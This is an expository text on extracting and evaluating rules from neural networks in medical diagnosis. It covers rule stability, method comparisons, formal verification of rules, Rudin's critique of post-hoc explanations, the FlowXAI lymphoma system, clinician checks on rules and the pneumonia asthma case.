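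The short recurrence rule for the Ljubljana data lost almost no accuracy on held-out patients, as Duch and colleagues would expect, whereas CN2's long rule lists for the Pima data lost nearly 28 percentage points. Their argument is reasonable for one or two thresholds, a few measurements and several hundred patients, but it doesn't cover a set of dozens of rules or a short rule whose genes were picked from thousands.

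### Why each fold gives different rules

In tenfold cross-validation, any two training groups share eight-ninths of their patients, yet the rules from them can look different. A tree-growing program chooses the condition with the highest gain at each step. If a condition on glucose has a gain of 0.280 bits and one on body mass index has 0.275, swapping a few patients can reverse their order. Every later condition then applies to a different group of patients, so the branches below can change too. The researcher also trains a new network for each fold, from new random weights, which can add to the differences between the rules.

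The average accuracy from cross-validation describes the rule-extraction procedure, not any particular set of rules. Researchers usually extract the published rules afterwards, using data from all the patients, and don't test them on new patients. If there are enough patients, they can solve this problem by setting aside a test group before they start.

To measure stability, a researcher can repeat the whole procedure, say 100 times on random resamples of the patients, and compare the resulting sets in pairs. One comparison is the share of new patients whom both sets classify alike, which is close to what El Mekkaoui and colleagues call consistency. Another is the overlap between the features they use:

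overlap = (features in both sets) / (features in either set)

If one run uses clump thickness and bare nuclei, and the next uses clump thickness and uniformity of cell size, they share one of three features, an overlap of 1/3. Two pairs drawn at random from the nine Wisconsin scores would overlap by 0.16 on average, so 1/3 is better than chance but still low. When a feature recurs, the spread of its thresholds also matters. A glucose threshold that stays between 148 and 154 across runs deserves more trust than one that varies between 120 and 170.

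Varying one thing at a time also helps locate the source of instability. If the rules change when the researcher keeps the same network and resamples only the patients used for extraction, the extraction method is unstable. If they change mainly when the network is retrained from different random weights, the networks may have learned different patterns. Instability also affects models that learn rules directly from data. *SR4-Fit* (2026), a thesis that proposes such a model, says that decision trees and earlier rule-based models often lack stability, and presents its own algorithm partly as a remedy.

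### Five methods on 15 datasets

Most papers on a new extraction method test it on a few datasets that its inventors chose. Vilone and Longo compared five existing methods on 15 public datasets in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods* (2021), using a network with two hidden layers for each dataset. Besides the five measures above, they scored how well the rules withstood small random changes to the inputs (robustness), how many of the classes the rules could predict, and how much the rules overlapped.

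The methods included TREPAN and REFNE. C4.5Rule-PANE labels real and random cases with the network's outputs and runs an ordinary rule learner on them. RxREN and RxNCM remove inputs the network doesn't need, then look for ranges of each remaining input separately. The table gives the median for each method across the 15 datasets.

| Method | Fidelity | Accuracy | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
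| C4.5Rule-PANE | 94.2% | 81.1% | 2,885 |
| TREPAN | 85.4% | 77.9% | 3 |
| RxREN | 36.0% | 55.1% | 1 |
| RxNCM | 32.8% | 27.4% | 2 |
| REFNE | 24.9% | 24.5% | 8,467 |

C4.5Rule-PANE had the highest fidelity on all 15 datasets and the highest accuracy on ten. It also predicted every class, and its rules never overlapped. But it always produced at least 397 rules, and on one dataset it produced 150,534. RxREN and RxNCM produced the fewest and shortest rules, but their fidelity was much lower. Vilone and Longo judged TREPAN the best compromise. It never produced more than nine rules, partly because they limited the size of its trees, but on one dataset its rules averaged 18 conditions.

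Several results show that a single measure can mislead. For credit card defaults, RxREN produced one rule, which predicted the same outcome for every client and still had 92.5% fidelity. On a chess dataset, REFNE produced no rules but scored perfectly for robustness, because the output of an empty rule set never changes. On a bank's marketing data, REFNE's rules covered 1% of clients and had 1% fidelity, because Vilone and Longo counted uncovered clients as disagreements. If they had counted them as agreements, as Boutay and colleagues do, the same rules would have had 100% fidelity.

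Another dataset consists of brain-wave recordings labelled by whether the person's eyes were open. The network was right about 55% of the time. The rules from C4.5Rule-PANE agreed with the network on 81.9% of the recordings and were 52.7% accurate. TREPAN's rules agreed with it less often (68.6%) but were more accurate (60.1%). The C4.5Rule-PANE rules are therefore a better choice for explaining the network, though TREPAN's would be better for replacing it.

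Vilone and Longo then used the Friedman test, which checks whether some methods rank consistently higher than others. Treating the eight measures as repeated trials, they found a significant difference on only one dataset, where REFNE was worst, and concluded that no method is superior overall. Combining the measures makes this conclusion almost unavoidable, because a method that ranks first for fidelity and last for brevity ends up in the middle. A researcher who cares mainly about one measure can still find a clear winner in the data. They also report a statistic of −1414 for the test across all the datasets, but a Friedman statistic can't be negative, so that result is best ignored.

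None of the 15 datasets involves diagnosis, and each has more than 12,000 records, so the ranking could be different with 300 patients. The comparison is also weak evidence about stability, because Vilone and Longo trained five networks per dataset and extracted rules only from the one with the best validation accuracy.

### Checking a rule for every possible patient

A rule with perfect fidelity on the test patients may still disagree with the network about the next patient. A stricter test is to prove that the rule holds for every possible input. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, defines a rule as a statement that if the inputs meet certain conditions, the network's output meets certain others. The rule applies to the network only if no input breaks it.

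Consider an invented network with two scores from 1 to 10, a and b, and two hidden units of a common modern type called ReLU. A ReLU unit outputs its total if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. The network calculates

result = ReLU(a − 4) − ReLU(b − 8)

and calls a lump malignant if the result is at least 2. Does the rule "if a is at least 7, then malignant" always hold? The first unit is on for all these patients, which leaves two cases:

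1. If b is at most 8, the second unit is off. The result is a − 4, which is at least 3, so the rule holds.
2. If b is above 8, the second unit is on. The result is a − b + 4. Its lowest value, at a = 7 and b = 10, is 1, so the rule fails.

The rule fails for only this one of the 40 combinations of whole-number scores it covers. It would have 100% fidelity on a test group without such a patient. Adding the condition "b is at most 9" makes the rule true for every input.

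The same approach works for any ReLU network. Fixing which units are on and which are off reduces the network to a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly check whether any input that produces that pattern breaks the rule. But the number of possible patterns doubles with each added unit, so 20 units have about a million patterns and 100 have about 10³⁰.

Cleverer methods can skip many of the patterns, but Wurm proves that checking a rule against a network is co-NP-complete. Anyone can quickly confirm a counterexample by running it through the network, but no known method can quickly determine in every case whether one exists. The proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of clauses with three alternatives each. Wurm constructs a network whose output reaches 1 only for an input that solves the 3-SAT problem, so the rule "the output always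 stays below 1" holds exactly when the problem has no solution. A fast method for checking rules on every network would therefore also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. The result applies equally to simple threshold rules, M-of-N rules and rules with weighted sums.

This is a worst case, and many diagnostic networks are small enough to check. The nine Wisconsin scores have exactly a billion possible combinations, and an ordinary computer could run all of them through a small network in minutes. For measurements with decimals, such as those in Wisconsin Diagnostic, a program would have to work through the patterns instead.

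A check over every possible input also covers patients who could not exist. A researcher can exclude some of them by adding conditions to the rule, for example that the worst nuclear area is at least as large as the average area. Because the check has only two outcomes, a rule that fails for one patient in a billion gets the same result as a rule that fails for half. The counterexample is often more useful than that result, since a clinician can judge whether such a patient might ever come in.

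Wurm also examines whole sets of rules. A set is consistent if some network could satisfy every rule in it, which is impossible when two rules cover the same input but give different outputs. It is exhaustive if it determines the output for every input. The thyroid rules would not be exhaustive without their ELSE rule, because their TSH thresholds leave a gap. Checking either property is also hard in the worst case. Another of his theorems implies that no finite set of such rules can determine a ReLU network's exact numerical output for every input unless that output is constant. Rules can still determine the class for every input, as Craven's three rules did for his five-feature network.

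### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

All these tests assume that the network is worth having. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that researchers should usually train a readable model from the start instead.

Her main claim is an empirical one, that complex models are often no more accurate than simple ones when the data are organised into meaningful features, as laboratory values are. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models brought larger gains, because it helped her team find errors in the data and correct false assumptions. On this view, comparing models on a fixed dataset underrates the readable ones, since researchers can improve the data after reading the results. For example, a team that read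 "insulin at most 10" in a rule from the Pima data would soon discover the false zeros.

Rudin also argues that explanations "must be wrong." If a set of rules matched the network perfectly, the hospital could use the rules and discard the network. If the rules match 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the user can't trust them or the network. Rules can also give the same answers as the network for different reasons. Rudin's example is a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Age and criminal history are both correlated with race in her data, so an explanation based on race could predict the model's answers well, although the model never uses race.

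Rudin's remaining objections are practical. A doctor who knows something that is missing from the record can't easily adjust a black box's risk estimate to account for it. Using a second model to explain the black box also means checking two models for faults instead of one. Complicated models also need more data entry. Rudin cites COMPAS, a commercial model used in US courts, which needs more than 130 inputs. With an error rate of 1% per input, about 73% of forms would contain at least one mistake. She reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS.

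Rudin proposes putting the burden of proof on whoever deploys the model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates this as a rule that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives without proving that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. Strictly, nobody can prove this, because there are always more models to try, so a workable version would require a serious attempt to find such a model.

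### Replies to Rudin

Rudin's argument about 90% agreement is weaker for extracted rules than for many other explanations, because a hospital that runs the rules beside the network can see every case in which their answers differ and warn the clinician. The hospital can't see when they agree for different reasons, so that part of Rudin's objection still applies.

Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply to critics who say that explanations made after training only approximate a model's reasoning. The journal's summary of the published version, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, lists three benefits that even an approximate explanation can have. It can improve clinicians' working understanding of the system, make their decisions with it more accurate, and help them justify those decisions. The first benefit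 seems right for a rule with known fidelity, because someone can use the rule to predict most of the network's answers without knowing how the network works. Only experiments with clinicians can settle whether the second is real. The third carries a risk, because a rule that gives a convincing but incorrect reason also makes a bad decision easier to justify.

*Position*, a paper about machine learning in science, compares such explanations with those of human experts, who often perform reliably and rationalise their judgements afterwards. The comparison supports using a system that has proved reliable, but it is less helpful to a clinician who wants to know whether the system is wrong about a particular patient.

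A different response is to test the black box instead of explaining it. Error Statistics' *The AI/ML Wars* (2022) recommends randomised controlled trials for high-risk uses. It discusses a 2021 article in *Science* by Babic and colleagues, which warns that the reasons generated to explain a black box's output are not necessarily the actual ones. A trial can show whether patients do better when doctors use a network, which no measure of fidelity can show. But its result is an average across the patients and hospitals in the trial. If the network relied on a quirk of those hospitals' equipment, a readable rule might reveal this before the network was used in a hospital with different machines.

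### Was the network needed?

Extracted rules can be tested by training readable models on the recorded diagnoses, using the same patients and splits, and comparing these models with both the network and the rules. The readable models have to be good ones. Rudin objects to comparing a 1984 decision-tree program with a 2018 deep network and concluding that readable models are inaccurate.

Older comparisons of networks with simpler models gave mixed results. On the Pima data, logistic models matched neural networks. A logistic model is in effect a network without hidden units, which converts a single weighted sum into a probability. If it does as well as a full network, the hidden units add nothing useful, and there is little reason to extract rules from them. On Wisconsin Diagnostic, the linear model tested by Li and colleagues did almost as well as the best classifier, and a decision tree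 grown directly from the thyroid data matched the best rules.

Japanese data on hepatobiliary disorders, which affect the liver and bile ducts, gave the opposite result. A set of 49 crisp rules (rules with sharp thresholds) correctly classified 103 of 163 test patients (63.2%), while the best method correctly classified 135 (82.8%), a gap too large to be chance. Having many rules did not help, perhaps because blood test results for different liver diseases overlap so much that no set of sharp cut-offs separates them. The gap is strong evidence against these rules but weaker evidence for networks, since other readable models might have done better than the rules.

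The METABRIC breast cancer results are a better argument for using a network. A decision tree program trained directly on the gene measurements made about four times as many errors as the network when predicting tumour subtype. Rules extracted with the network's help made up nearly half of the difference. But Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did not test a logistic model, which might have narrowed the gap. On the diabetes datasets, the rules that Lotfian Delouee and colleagues derived with a transformer also beat rules learned directly from the data, though that lead may be inflated.

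*Interpretable Predictive Modeling for Medical Data Using Boolean Rule-aware Regression* (2026) introduces a method for learning readable models directly from patient data. The method builds rules with up to three conditions each and combines them in a weighted sum, with a penalty for each extra rule. The paper reports "competitive discrimination" on six medical datasets, including both Wisconsin ones. Nearly every method does well on the Wisconsin data, so results on harder problems would be more persuasive.

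### A rule-based system for lymphoma

In July 2026, Thrun, Hoffmann and colleagues published a much larger test in *Self-explaining artificial intelligence for the classification of B cell non-Hodgkin lymphoma*. They built FlowXAI, a rule-based system for a group of blood and lymph cancers. Its data come from flow cytometry, in which a laboratory attaches fluorescent antibodies to blood cells and a machine measures each cell's glow. One tube yields 50,000 or more measured events, which makes the problem far harder than working from nine scores per patient.

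FlowXAI learns its rules directly from the data. Separate modules search for informative groups of cells, defined by thresholds on the antibody markers, and a decision tree combines the modules' outputs. The system also labels each diagnosis "confident", "probable" or "challenging" according to how closely the modules agree. A specialist can inspect the groups of cells used for a diagnosis, but tracing every module's contribution to it would take much longer than reading a two-condition rule.

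Thrun and colleagues mainly report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is harder to inflate than accuracy when some classes are rare. For two classes, it is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of ill and healthy patients classified correctly, FP is the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed cases. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. In the example of 1,000 patients above, the network scores 0.58 and the rules with 95% fidelity score 0.20. These scores show much more clearly than the accuracies, 90% and 85%, that the rules perform worse than the network.

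The team tested FlowXAI on 19,493 blood samples from a Munich laboratory, randomly splitting them into training and test groups 100 times. FlowXAI distinguished lymphoma from healthy samples with 94.2% accuracy. Its average Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for naming the subtype was 0.818, compared with 0.83 for a deep network published by other researchers. The network's figure comes from a single split, so a difference of about 0.01 is too small to show that either system is better.

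Some of the paper's stronger comparisons give FlowXAI an advantage. Its MCC rises to 0.851, above the network's, when the team leaves out the 11% of samples labelled "challenging". The network had to classify every sample, and its score would probably rise too if it could skip the ones it was least sure of. The labels are still useful, because FlowXAI was correct for 94.3% of the diagnoses labelled confident, 86.9% of those labelled probable and 79.5% of those labelled challenging.

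FlowXAI was also trained on far fewer samples than the network, 512 compared with 18,274. It reached an MCC of 0.87 on the samples it labelled confident, which were just under half of the test samples. The MCC was 0.62 for the probable group and 0.23 for the challenging group, which made up 21% of the samples. A small hospital could use such a system for the clear cases, but it would still need a specialist for the rest.

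Two conventional models in the same study support Rudin's main claim. Using one tube at a time, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, had average MCCs of 0.79, 0.72 and 0.71, and a linear model had 0.79, 0.73 and 0.72. The random forest did no better than the simpler linear model, even with data this rich. However, the linear model's inputs were statistical summaries of the cells rather than measurements a doctor would recognise.

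Thrun and colleagues retrained FlowXAI on 200 samples from a second laboratory that used different antibodies. It was 99% accurate at recognising lymphoma in the cases it classified confidently, which were 57% of the test samples, and 69% accurate in the challenging ones. This is evidence that the method transfers, but not that one laboratory's rules work in another. They call for tests on future patients, and the system is offered on Philipps-University Marburg's public site, *PLAIT*, with a notice that it is not intended for use in diagnostic procedures.

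## What a clinician can check in a rule

Measuring a rule's accuracy and fidelity requires counting patients, but a clinician can check whether its conditions make medical sense and whether a doctor could act on them mostly by reading the rule. The first three checks below need little more than the rules and a description of the data. The others also need patient counts or a comparison with current practice.

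1. Does each measurement point in the right direction?
2. Do the threshold and unit fit the test named in the rule?
3. Would a doctor have the measurement, with the same value, when making the decision?
4. Which patients does each rule cover, and which did the researchers leave out of the data?
5. Which ill patients do the rules miss?
6. What happens to a patient whom no rule covers?
7. Where do the rules conflict with the clinical protocol?

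### Direction

A clinician can quickly check whether the rules link worse values to disease by inventing two patients, one with the healthiest possible values and one with the worst, and running both through the rules.

In 2000, Duch and colleagues published rules for Wisconsin Original that classify lumps with low scores as malignant, although high scores point towards cancer in these data. Duch's later list of rules has the same problem. In one set of five, the first rule classifies a lump as malignant if clump thickness is below 6, uniformity of cell shape below 4, bare nuclei below 2 and bland chromatin below 5. A lump that scores 1 on every feature meets all four conditions, so the rule classifies it as malignant. A lump that scores 10 on every feature meets none of the five rules, so the ELSE rule classifies it as benign.

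The list shows that the class names are swapped. In another set, the first "malignant" rule is 99.5% accurate with two errors, so about 400 patients must meet its conditions. The dataset has only 241 malignant lumps but 458 benign ones, so the rule must be for benign lumps. The simplest rule in the list, which uses only uniformity of cell size, names the classes correctly. Someone probably swapped the two names when writing up the longer sets.

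The swap also changes what the errors mean, although accuracy is 96.0% either way. According to the list, the five rules classify 3 benign lumps as malignant and 25 malignant lumps as benign, which would be a sensitivity of 89.6%. With the names corrected, the rules miss 3 cancers and raise 25 false alarms, and sensitivity is 98.8%.

Feature numbers can cause a similar mistake. In the 2000 paper, f2 is clump thickness, but in the list it is uniformity of cell size. Anyone who uses the list to interpret the paper's rules will apply the thresholds to the wrong scores.

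A surprising direction is sometimes correct, as in the hepatitis rule on "protime", a column that probably holds a percentage instead of a time.

### Threshold and unit

A threshold is meaningful only for a particular test, done in a particular way. In their study of the Pima data, Sirocchi and colleagues compared neural networks with two rules that they describe as a clinical protocol:

- if body mass index is at least 30 and glucose is at least 126, then diabetes
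- if body mass index is at most 25 and glucose is at most 100, then healthy

The glucose column in these data gives the level measured two hours after a sugary drink. The American Diabetes Association's *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* (2025) sets the diagnostic threshold at 126 mg/dl for a fasting test and 200 mg/dl for the two-hour test. The table shows its criteria in mg/dl, with the normal ranges from the MSD Manuals' *Diagnostic Criteria for Diabetes Mellitus and Prediabetes*.

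| | Fasting | Two hours after the drink |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Below 100 | Below 140 |
| Prediabetes | 100–125 | 140–199 |
| Diabetes | 126 or more | 200 or more |

A woman with a body mass index of 31 and a two-hour glucose of 130 therefore has a normal result, yet the first rule classifies her as diabetic. Raising the rule's glucose threshold to the correct diagnostic value of 200 wouldn't help, because nobody in the dataset reaches it. The American Diabetes Association also requires two abnormal results for a diagnosis unless the person's glucose is unmistakably high, and the rule uses only one.

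The threshold of 126 is easier to defend when the rule is used to predict diabetes. A decision-tree program in Duch's list learned a similar rule from the same women, predicting diabetes if glucose is above 144.5, or if it is above 123.5 and body mass index is above 32.55. This rule identifies 163 of the 268 women who developed diabetes, compared with 109 for the rule with thresholds of 151 and 47. Thresholds near 126 can therefore be useful for predicting diabetes in heavier women in this community. But the evidence for them comes from these women's records, and a clinician shouldn't accept 126 just because a guideline for a different test uses it.

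Clinicians also need to check a rule's units. Many countries report glucose in mmol/l, in which 126 mg/dl is 7.0. Suppose a hospital that uses mmol/l adopts the rule "healthy if glucose is at most 151 and body mass index is at most 47" without converting 151 from mg/dl. Every patient would meet the glucose condition, even one with a dangerously high level of 15 mmol/l (270 mg/dl), so the program would classify everyone with a body mass index of 47 or less as healthy.

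### When the measurement becomes available

The Cleveland rules depend on heart scans that a family doctor doesn't have when deciding on a referral. The problem is less obvious when the doctor has the right test but the dataset contains a later result.

In the 1990s, a Pittsburgh project tried to identify pneumonia patients who could safely be treated at home. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the project's rule learner, which worked directly from patient records. The paper states that an emergency doctor would typically have all 47 findings the program used. However, *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) explains that the database recorded the most abnormal finding from the first 48 hours in hospital.

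One of the learned rules predicts a high risk of death if systolic blood pressure is below 60. Suppose a patient arrives with a pressure of 110, and it falls to 58 the next night. The database contains 58, so the rule appears to identify her as high-risk. But in the emergency room, the doctor would enter 110 and the rule would not flag her. Tests on these records can therefore make the rule look more useful for deciding whether to admit a patient than it would be. A clinician should ask when a measurement was taken and which of several results the researchers used.

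### Who is covered

Adding rules that each apply to very few people can make a rule set more accurate. In Duch's example of 106 patients with suspected appendicitis, three rules were right for 97 (91.5%) and seven rules were right for 103 (97.2%). Duch calls the longer set "strong overfitting" because its rules classify only one or two patients each. A clinician can spot such rules if the number of patients each rule covers is printed beside it.

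Coverage also depends on which patients the researchers left out. Ambrosino and colleagues excluded pneumonia patients who had AIDS or HIV or had been in hospital during the previous week. Their rules don't state these exclusions, so a clinician should read each rule as if it began "if the patient does not have HIV". Every patient in the data had also been admitted to hospital, although the purpose was to decide who could stay at home.

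The way a file stores its values can also change which patients a rule covers. Another pneumonia rule predicts low risk for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen pressure is above 47.5. Cooper and colleagues list 76 or more as normal, so a 22-year-old with a pressure of 50 is severely short of oxygen, and few doctors would send her home because of this rule.

The database also stored both normal and missing values as zero. If the rule learner used those zeros, the condition "above 47.5" excludes every patient with normal oxygen and covers only those whose reading was abnormal but not among the very lowest. This is hard to spot from the rule's wording. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, found that 91% of patients in the pneumonia data had a recorded heart rate of zero.

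### Who is missed

The number of missed patients is more useful when a clinician can trace it to individual rules. In the set of five breast cancer rules, with the class names corrected, four rules make no errors. All three missed cancers come from the other rule, which classifies 39 lumps as benign. It applies when the bare nuclei score is between 2 and 7 and four other scores are low or moderate.

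A clinician could consider deleting this rule. The other four rules all require a bare nuclei score below 2, so none of them covers these 39 patients, and the ELSE rule would classify all 39 lumps as malignant. The edited set would miss none of the 241 cancers in the data, but false alarms would rise from 25 to 61. Whether the extra false alarms are acceptable depends on how serious the next test is, which a clinician can judge better than a program can. The edited set might still miss cancers in new patients, because these counts come from the same data used to extract the rules.

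Researchers can build this judgement into the method that selects the rules. Ambrosino and colleagues set a penalty for each kind of error in their program and raised the penalty for classifying a patient who died as low-risk. The table compares two of the resulting rule sets on 4,352 test patients, of whom 451 died.

| | Equal costs | Missed death costs 30 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Patients classified as low-risk | 4,305 | 1,521 |
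| Deaths among them | 422 (9.8%) | 15 (1.0%) |
| Survivors classified as high-risk | 18 | 2,395 |
| Accuracy | 89.9% | 44.6% |

The first set is useless for its purpose, because it classifies almost everyone as low-risk, including 94% of the patients who died. A published ranking by accuracy would still place it above the second set, because it is twice as accurate. The project's clinicians wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients classified as low-risk, which the second set achieved. They also cared how many patients it could place in that group, since each might be treated at home.

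### What the ELSE rule does

The ELSE rule determines the diagnosis for unusual patients and often for those with incomplete records. A reviewer can check its effect by working out which diagnosis the rules give a patient about whom nothing is known.

The pneumonia program classified a patient who matched no rule as high-risk. Ambrosino and colleagues chose this default because giving it to every patient had the lowest cost under the costs they used. They also used it to break ties between conflicting rules. If the default was wrong, the likely result was an unnecessary hospital stay. In the two-condition breast cancer rule, by contrast, the ELSE rule classifies a lump that meets neither condition as benign, such as one with a clump thickness of 5 and no score for bare nuclei.

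With the corrected labels, the five breast cancer rules are cautious by default, because they classify any lump that does not look clearly benign as malignant. But if the software stores missing scores as zero, a lump with no scores meets every "below" condition in the first rule, so the software classifies it as benign without reaching the ELSE rule.

Some rule sets have no default answer for patients who match none of the rules. The two diabetes protocol rules don't cover a woman with a body mass index of 24 and a two-hour glucose of 180, although her glucose is in the prediabetes range. Leaving the result blank may be safer than guessing, provided the screen shows a blank and not "no diabetes found".

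### Conflict with the protocol

A new model can be more accurate than the existing protocol and still make errors that the protocol would have avoided. Sirocchi and colleagues argue that hospitals may reject such a model, partly because of liability and partly because patients would get inconsistent care. They propose measuring the problem with relative accuracy:

relative accuracy = (patients whom both the protocol and the model get right) / (patients whom the protocol gets right)

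Suppose the protocol is right for 200 patients and the model is right for 180 of them. The model's relative accuracy is 0.90, and the other 20 patients would be worse off if the hospital replaced the protocol with the model.

Sirocchi and colleagues trained one network on the Pima data alone and a second that also used the two protocol rules. In training the second, they gave 2.5 times the usual weight to every woman whom the protocol classified correctly. These are the averages from ten runs of tenfold cross-validation:

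| | Data only | Data and protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Relative accuracy | 0.903 | 0.965 |
| Accuracy | 0.762 | 0.765 |
| Sensitivity | 0.599 | 0.689 |
| Precision | 0.684 | 0.657 |

Precision is the share of women classified as diabetic who did develop diabetes. At these rates, across all 768 women, the second network would correctly identify about 24 more who developed diabetes but wrongly flag about 22 more who did not, so its accuracy is almost the same as the first network's.

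Both networks were right about every healthy woman whom the protocol classified correctly, so the whole gain in relative accuracy came from women who developed diabetes. The published figures imply that women who developed diabetes made up about three-quarters of the group the protocol classified correctly, compared with 35% of the dataset. Extra weight on that group therefore went mostly to future diabetes patients, which would likely raise sensitivity and lower precision.

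Lowering the first network's cut-off might have had much the same effect, but the study doesn't report that comparison. Its AUC values equal the averages of sensitivity and specificity, which suggests that the researchers calculated them from yes-or-no answers at a single cut-off.

The fasting threshold also affects what relative accuracy measures. A heavy woman with a two-hour glucose of 130 who later developed diabetes counts as a success for the protocol. A model that misses her loses relative accuracy, although a doctor following the actual diagnostic criteria would not have called her diabetic either. The measure leaves out patients the protocol gets wrong or doesn't cover. A model could copy the protocol wherever it is right, guess for all other patients and score a perfect 1, so readers need to see ordinary accuracy as well.

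Agreement on the answer doesn't guarantee agreement on the reasons, so Sirocchi and colleagues also compared the rules themselves. They extracted between 2 and 12 rules from each network with CART. They then divided each measurement at every threshold used in any of the rules and recorded which intervals each rule allows. For a simplified example, take the protocol's diabetes rule and an invented extracted rule, "if glucose is at least 150, then diabetes":

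| Interval | Protocol rule | Extracted rule | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass index below 30 | No | Yes | No |
| Body mass index 30 or more | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Glucose below 126 | No | No | Yes |
| Glucose 126–149 | Yes | No | No |
| Glucose 150 or more | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rules match on three of five intervals, so their similarity is 0.6. The program makes this comparison for the rules that apply to each patient, then averages the results. The second network's rules were closer to the protocol at every rule-set size, even for patients whom the protocol and both networks classified correctly. In sets of more than five rules, they also varied less between training runs, apparently because of the protocol.

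The score counts every interval equally, however many patients it contains, and it can't show which of two conflicting rules is medically correct, so a clinician still has to read the mismatches. In this example, the important mismatch is that the extracted rule does not use body weight.

### The asthma rule

The best-known case of a clinical rule that worried its readers comes from the pneumonia project. Caruana and colleagues report that a rule learner found that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. (Caruana had worked on the original project. Ambrosino and colleagues, who describe the rule learner, don't print this rule.)

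The pattern in the data was real. Doctors knew that pneumonia was dangerous for people with asthma and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. But the project was meant to identify patients who could safely stay at home, and without hospital treatment people with asthma would have been at much higher risk. A program that followed the rule could have denied them the care that had lowered their death rate.

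Testing on held-out patients would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same intensive care and the rule would have correctly predicted their survival. But the rule fails the check on direction, and any doctor who reads it can see that something is wrong.

The rule learner found the asthma rule in the patient records, not in a neural network. The researchers inferred that the networks, the most accurate models in the project, must have learned the pattern too. They knew several ways to fix it, such as removing asthma from the data and retraining, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that they couldn't see. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive treatment, a network might have learned to send them home. The team decided not to use the networks on patients and chose logistic regression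 instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but the team could correct it by changing one weight.

This caution may have reduced accuracy only slightly. Cooper and colleagues compared eight models on 14,199 patients and found error rates within one percentage point of each other across the range that mattered for home treatment. On another of the project's datasets, though, the network's AUC was 0.86 and logistic regression's was 0.77, so the safer choice could have reduced performance substantially there.

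The fear of hidden patterns was reasonable. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a model that adds up a separate, readable curve for each measurement, plus a few combinations of two. It showed the asthma pattern again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. They suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more intensive treatment. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a 2017 talk, Caruana says that the old network had probably learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease, but the rule learner had not found them. Reading the rule learner's rules had therefore exposed one fault in the network but probably missed at least two more. Rules extracted from the network might have included them, but only if they had high fidelity for those groups of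 patients.

### What reading can't reveal

Someone reading the asthma rule could see that it was suspicious, but needed outside knowledge to explain it. The 46 findings in the data included asthma and wheezing but not whether the patient went to intensive care. No rule could therefore include intensive care, and asthma served as a proxy for it.

Wrong or generous labels are just as hard to see in a rule. Cooper and colleagues counted a patient as alive if the hospital had discharged or transferred her, or if she was still alive there after 60 days. A patient who was transferred and died the next day therefore counted as a survivor. If a rule covered many such patients, "low risk" would partly mean "likely to be transferred", and a clinician could not tell this from the rule's wording.

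A clinician also can't tell from a rule whether patients or treatments have changed since the data were collected. The pneumonia records date from 1987 and 1988, and a hospital today would have different treatments and perhaps different patients. Using a rule can also change treatment. If doctors stopped sending people with asthma to intensive care because a rule classified them as low-risk, more of them would die and the rule would become false. A hospital can detect that a rule has become false only by continuing to compare its predictions with what happens to patients.

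Finally, a plausible set of rules can make different predictions from the network it accompanies. Sirocchi and colleagues report fidelity of just above 0.85 for their smallest rule sets, so the rules and the network gave different predictions for as many as one woman in seven. These women can be identified only by running both on the same patients.

### Auditable and correct

Newer systems can record every step from a patient's data to a recommendation, which makes review easier but doesn't make the recommendation right. Das, Sil and Sarkar (2026) draw this distinction in *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning*. Their program explains results from a knowledge graph, a collection of encoded medical facts and the links between them. For each patient, it considers dengue, malaria and influenza, and records the facts used, the rules applied, the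 conclusions and their sources. It can recommend only actions listed in a policy that two of the authors reviewed as clinicians.

Das and colleagues separate three kinds of validity. Structural validity means the recorded values, sources and rule names are consistent. Semantic validity means the program faithfully encodes the intended medical knowledge, including its thresholds. Clinical validity means using the program improves decisions or outcomes. They tested only structural validity. All 203,202 numerical comparisons between different parts of the output matched, and a checking program caught all 450 faults they had deliberately introduced, such as an unknown rule name.

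The breast cancer rules with swapped labels could pass tests of this kind. Each rule has conditions, a conclusion and a published source, and a program could accurately record how it used the rules to classify a benign-looking lump as malignant.

One of the team's experiments shows that a traceable recommendation can still be wrong. For 30 patients, each checked for three diseases, the team made the program treat some recorded evidence as missing, including partly recorded evidence. The recommendations changed in 20 of the 90 results. In ten of the dengue results, the program no longer counted hemoconcentration, a thickening of the blood that is a warning sign in dengue, and recommended rest and fluids by mouth instead of urgent review. The researchers reproduced every change by replaying the rules, so the milder advice followed from its recorded premises as strictly as the urgent advice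 had.

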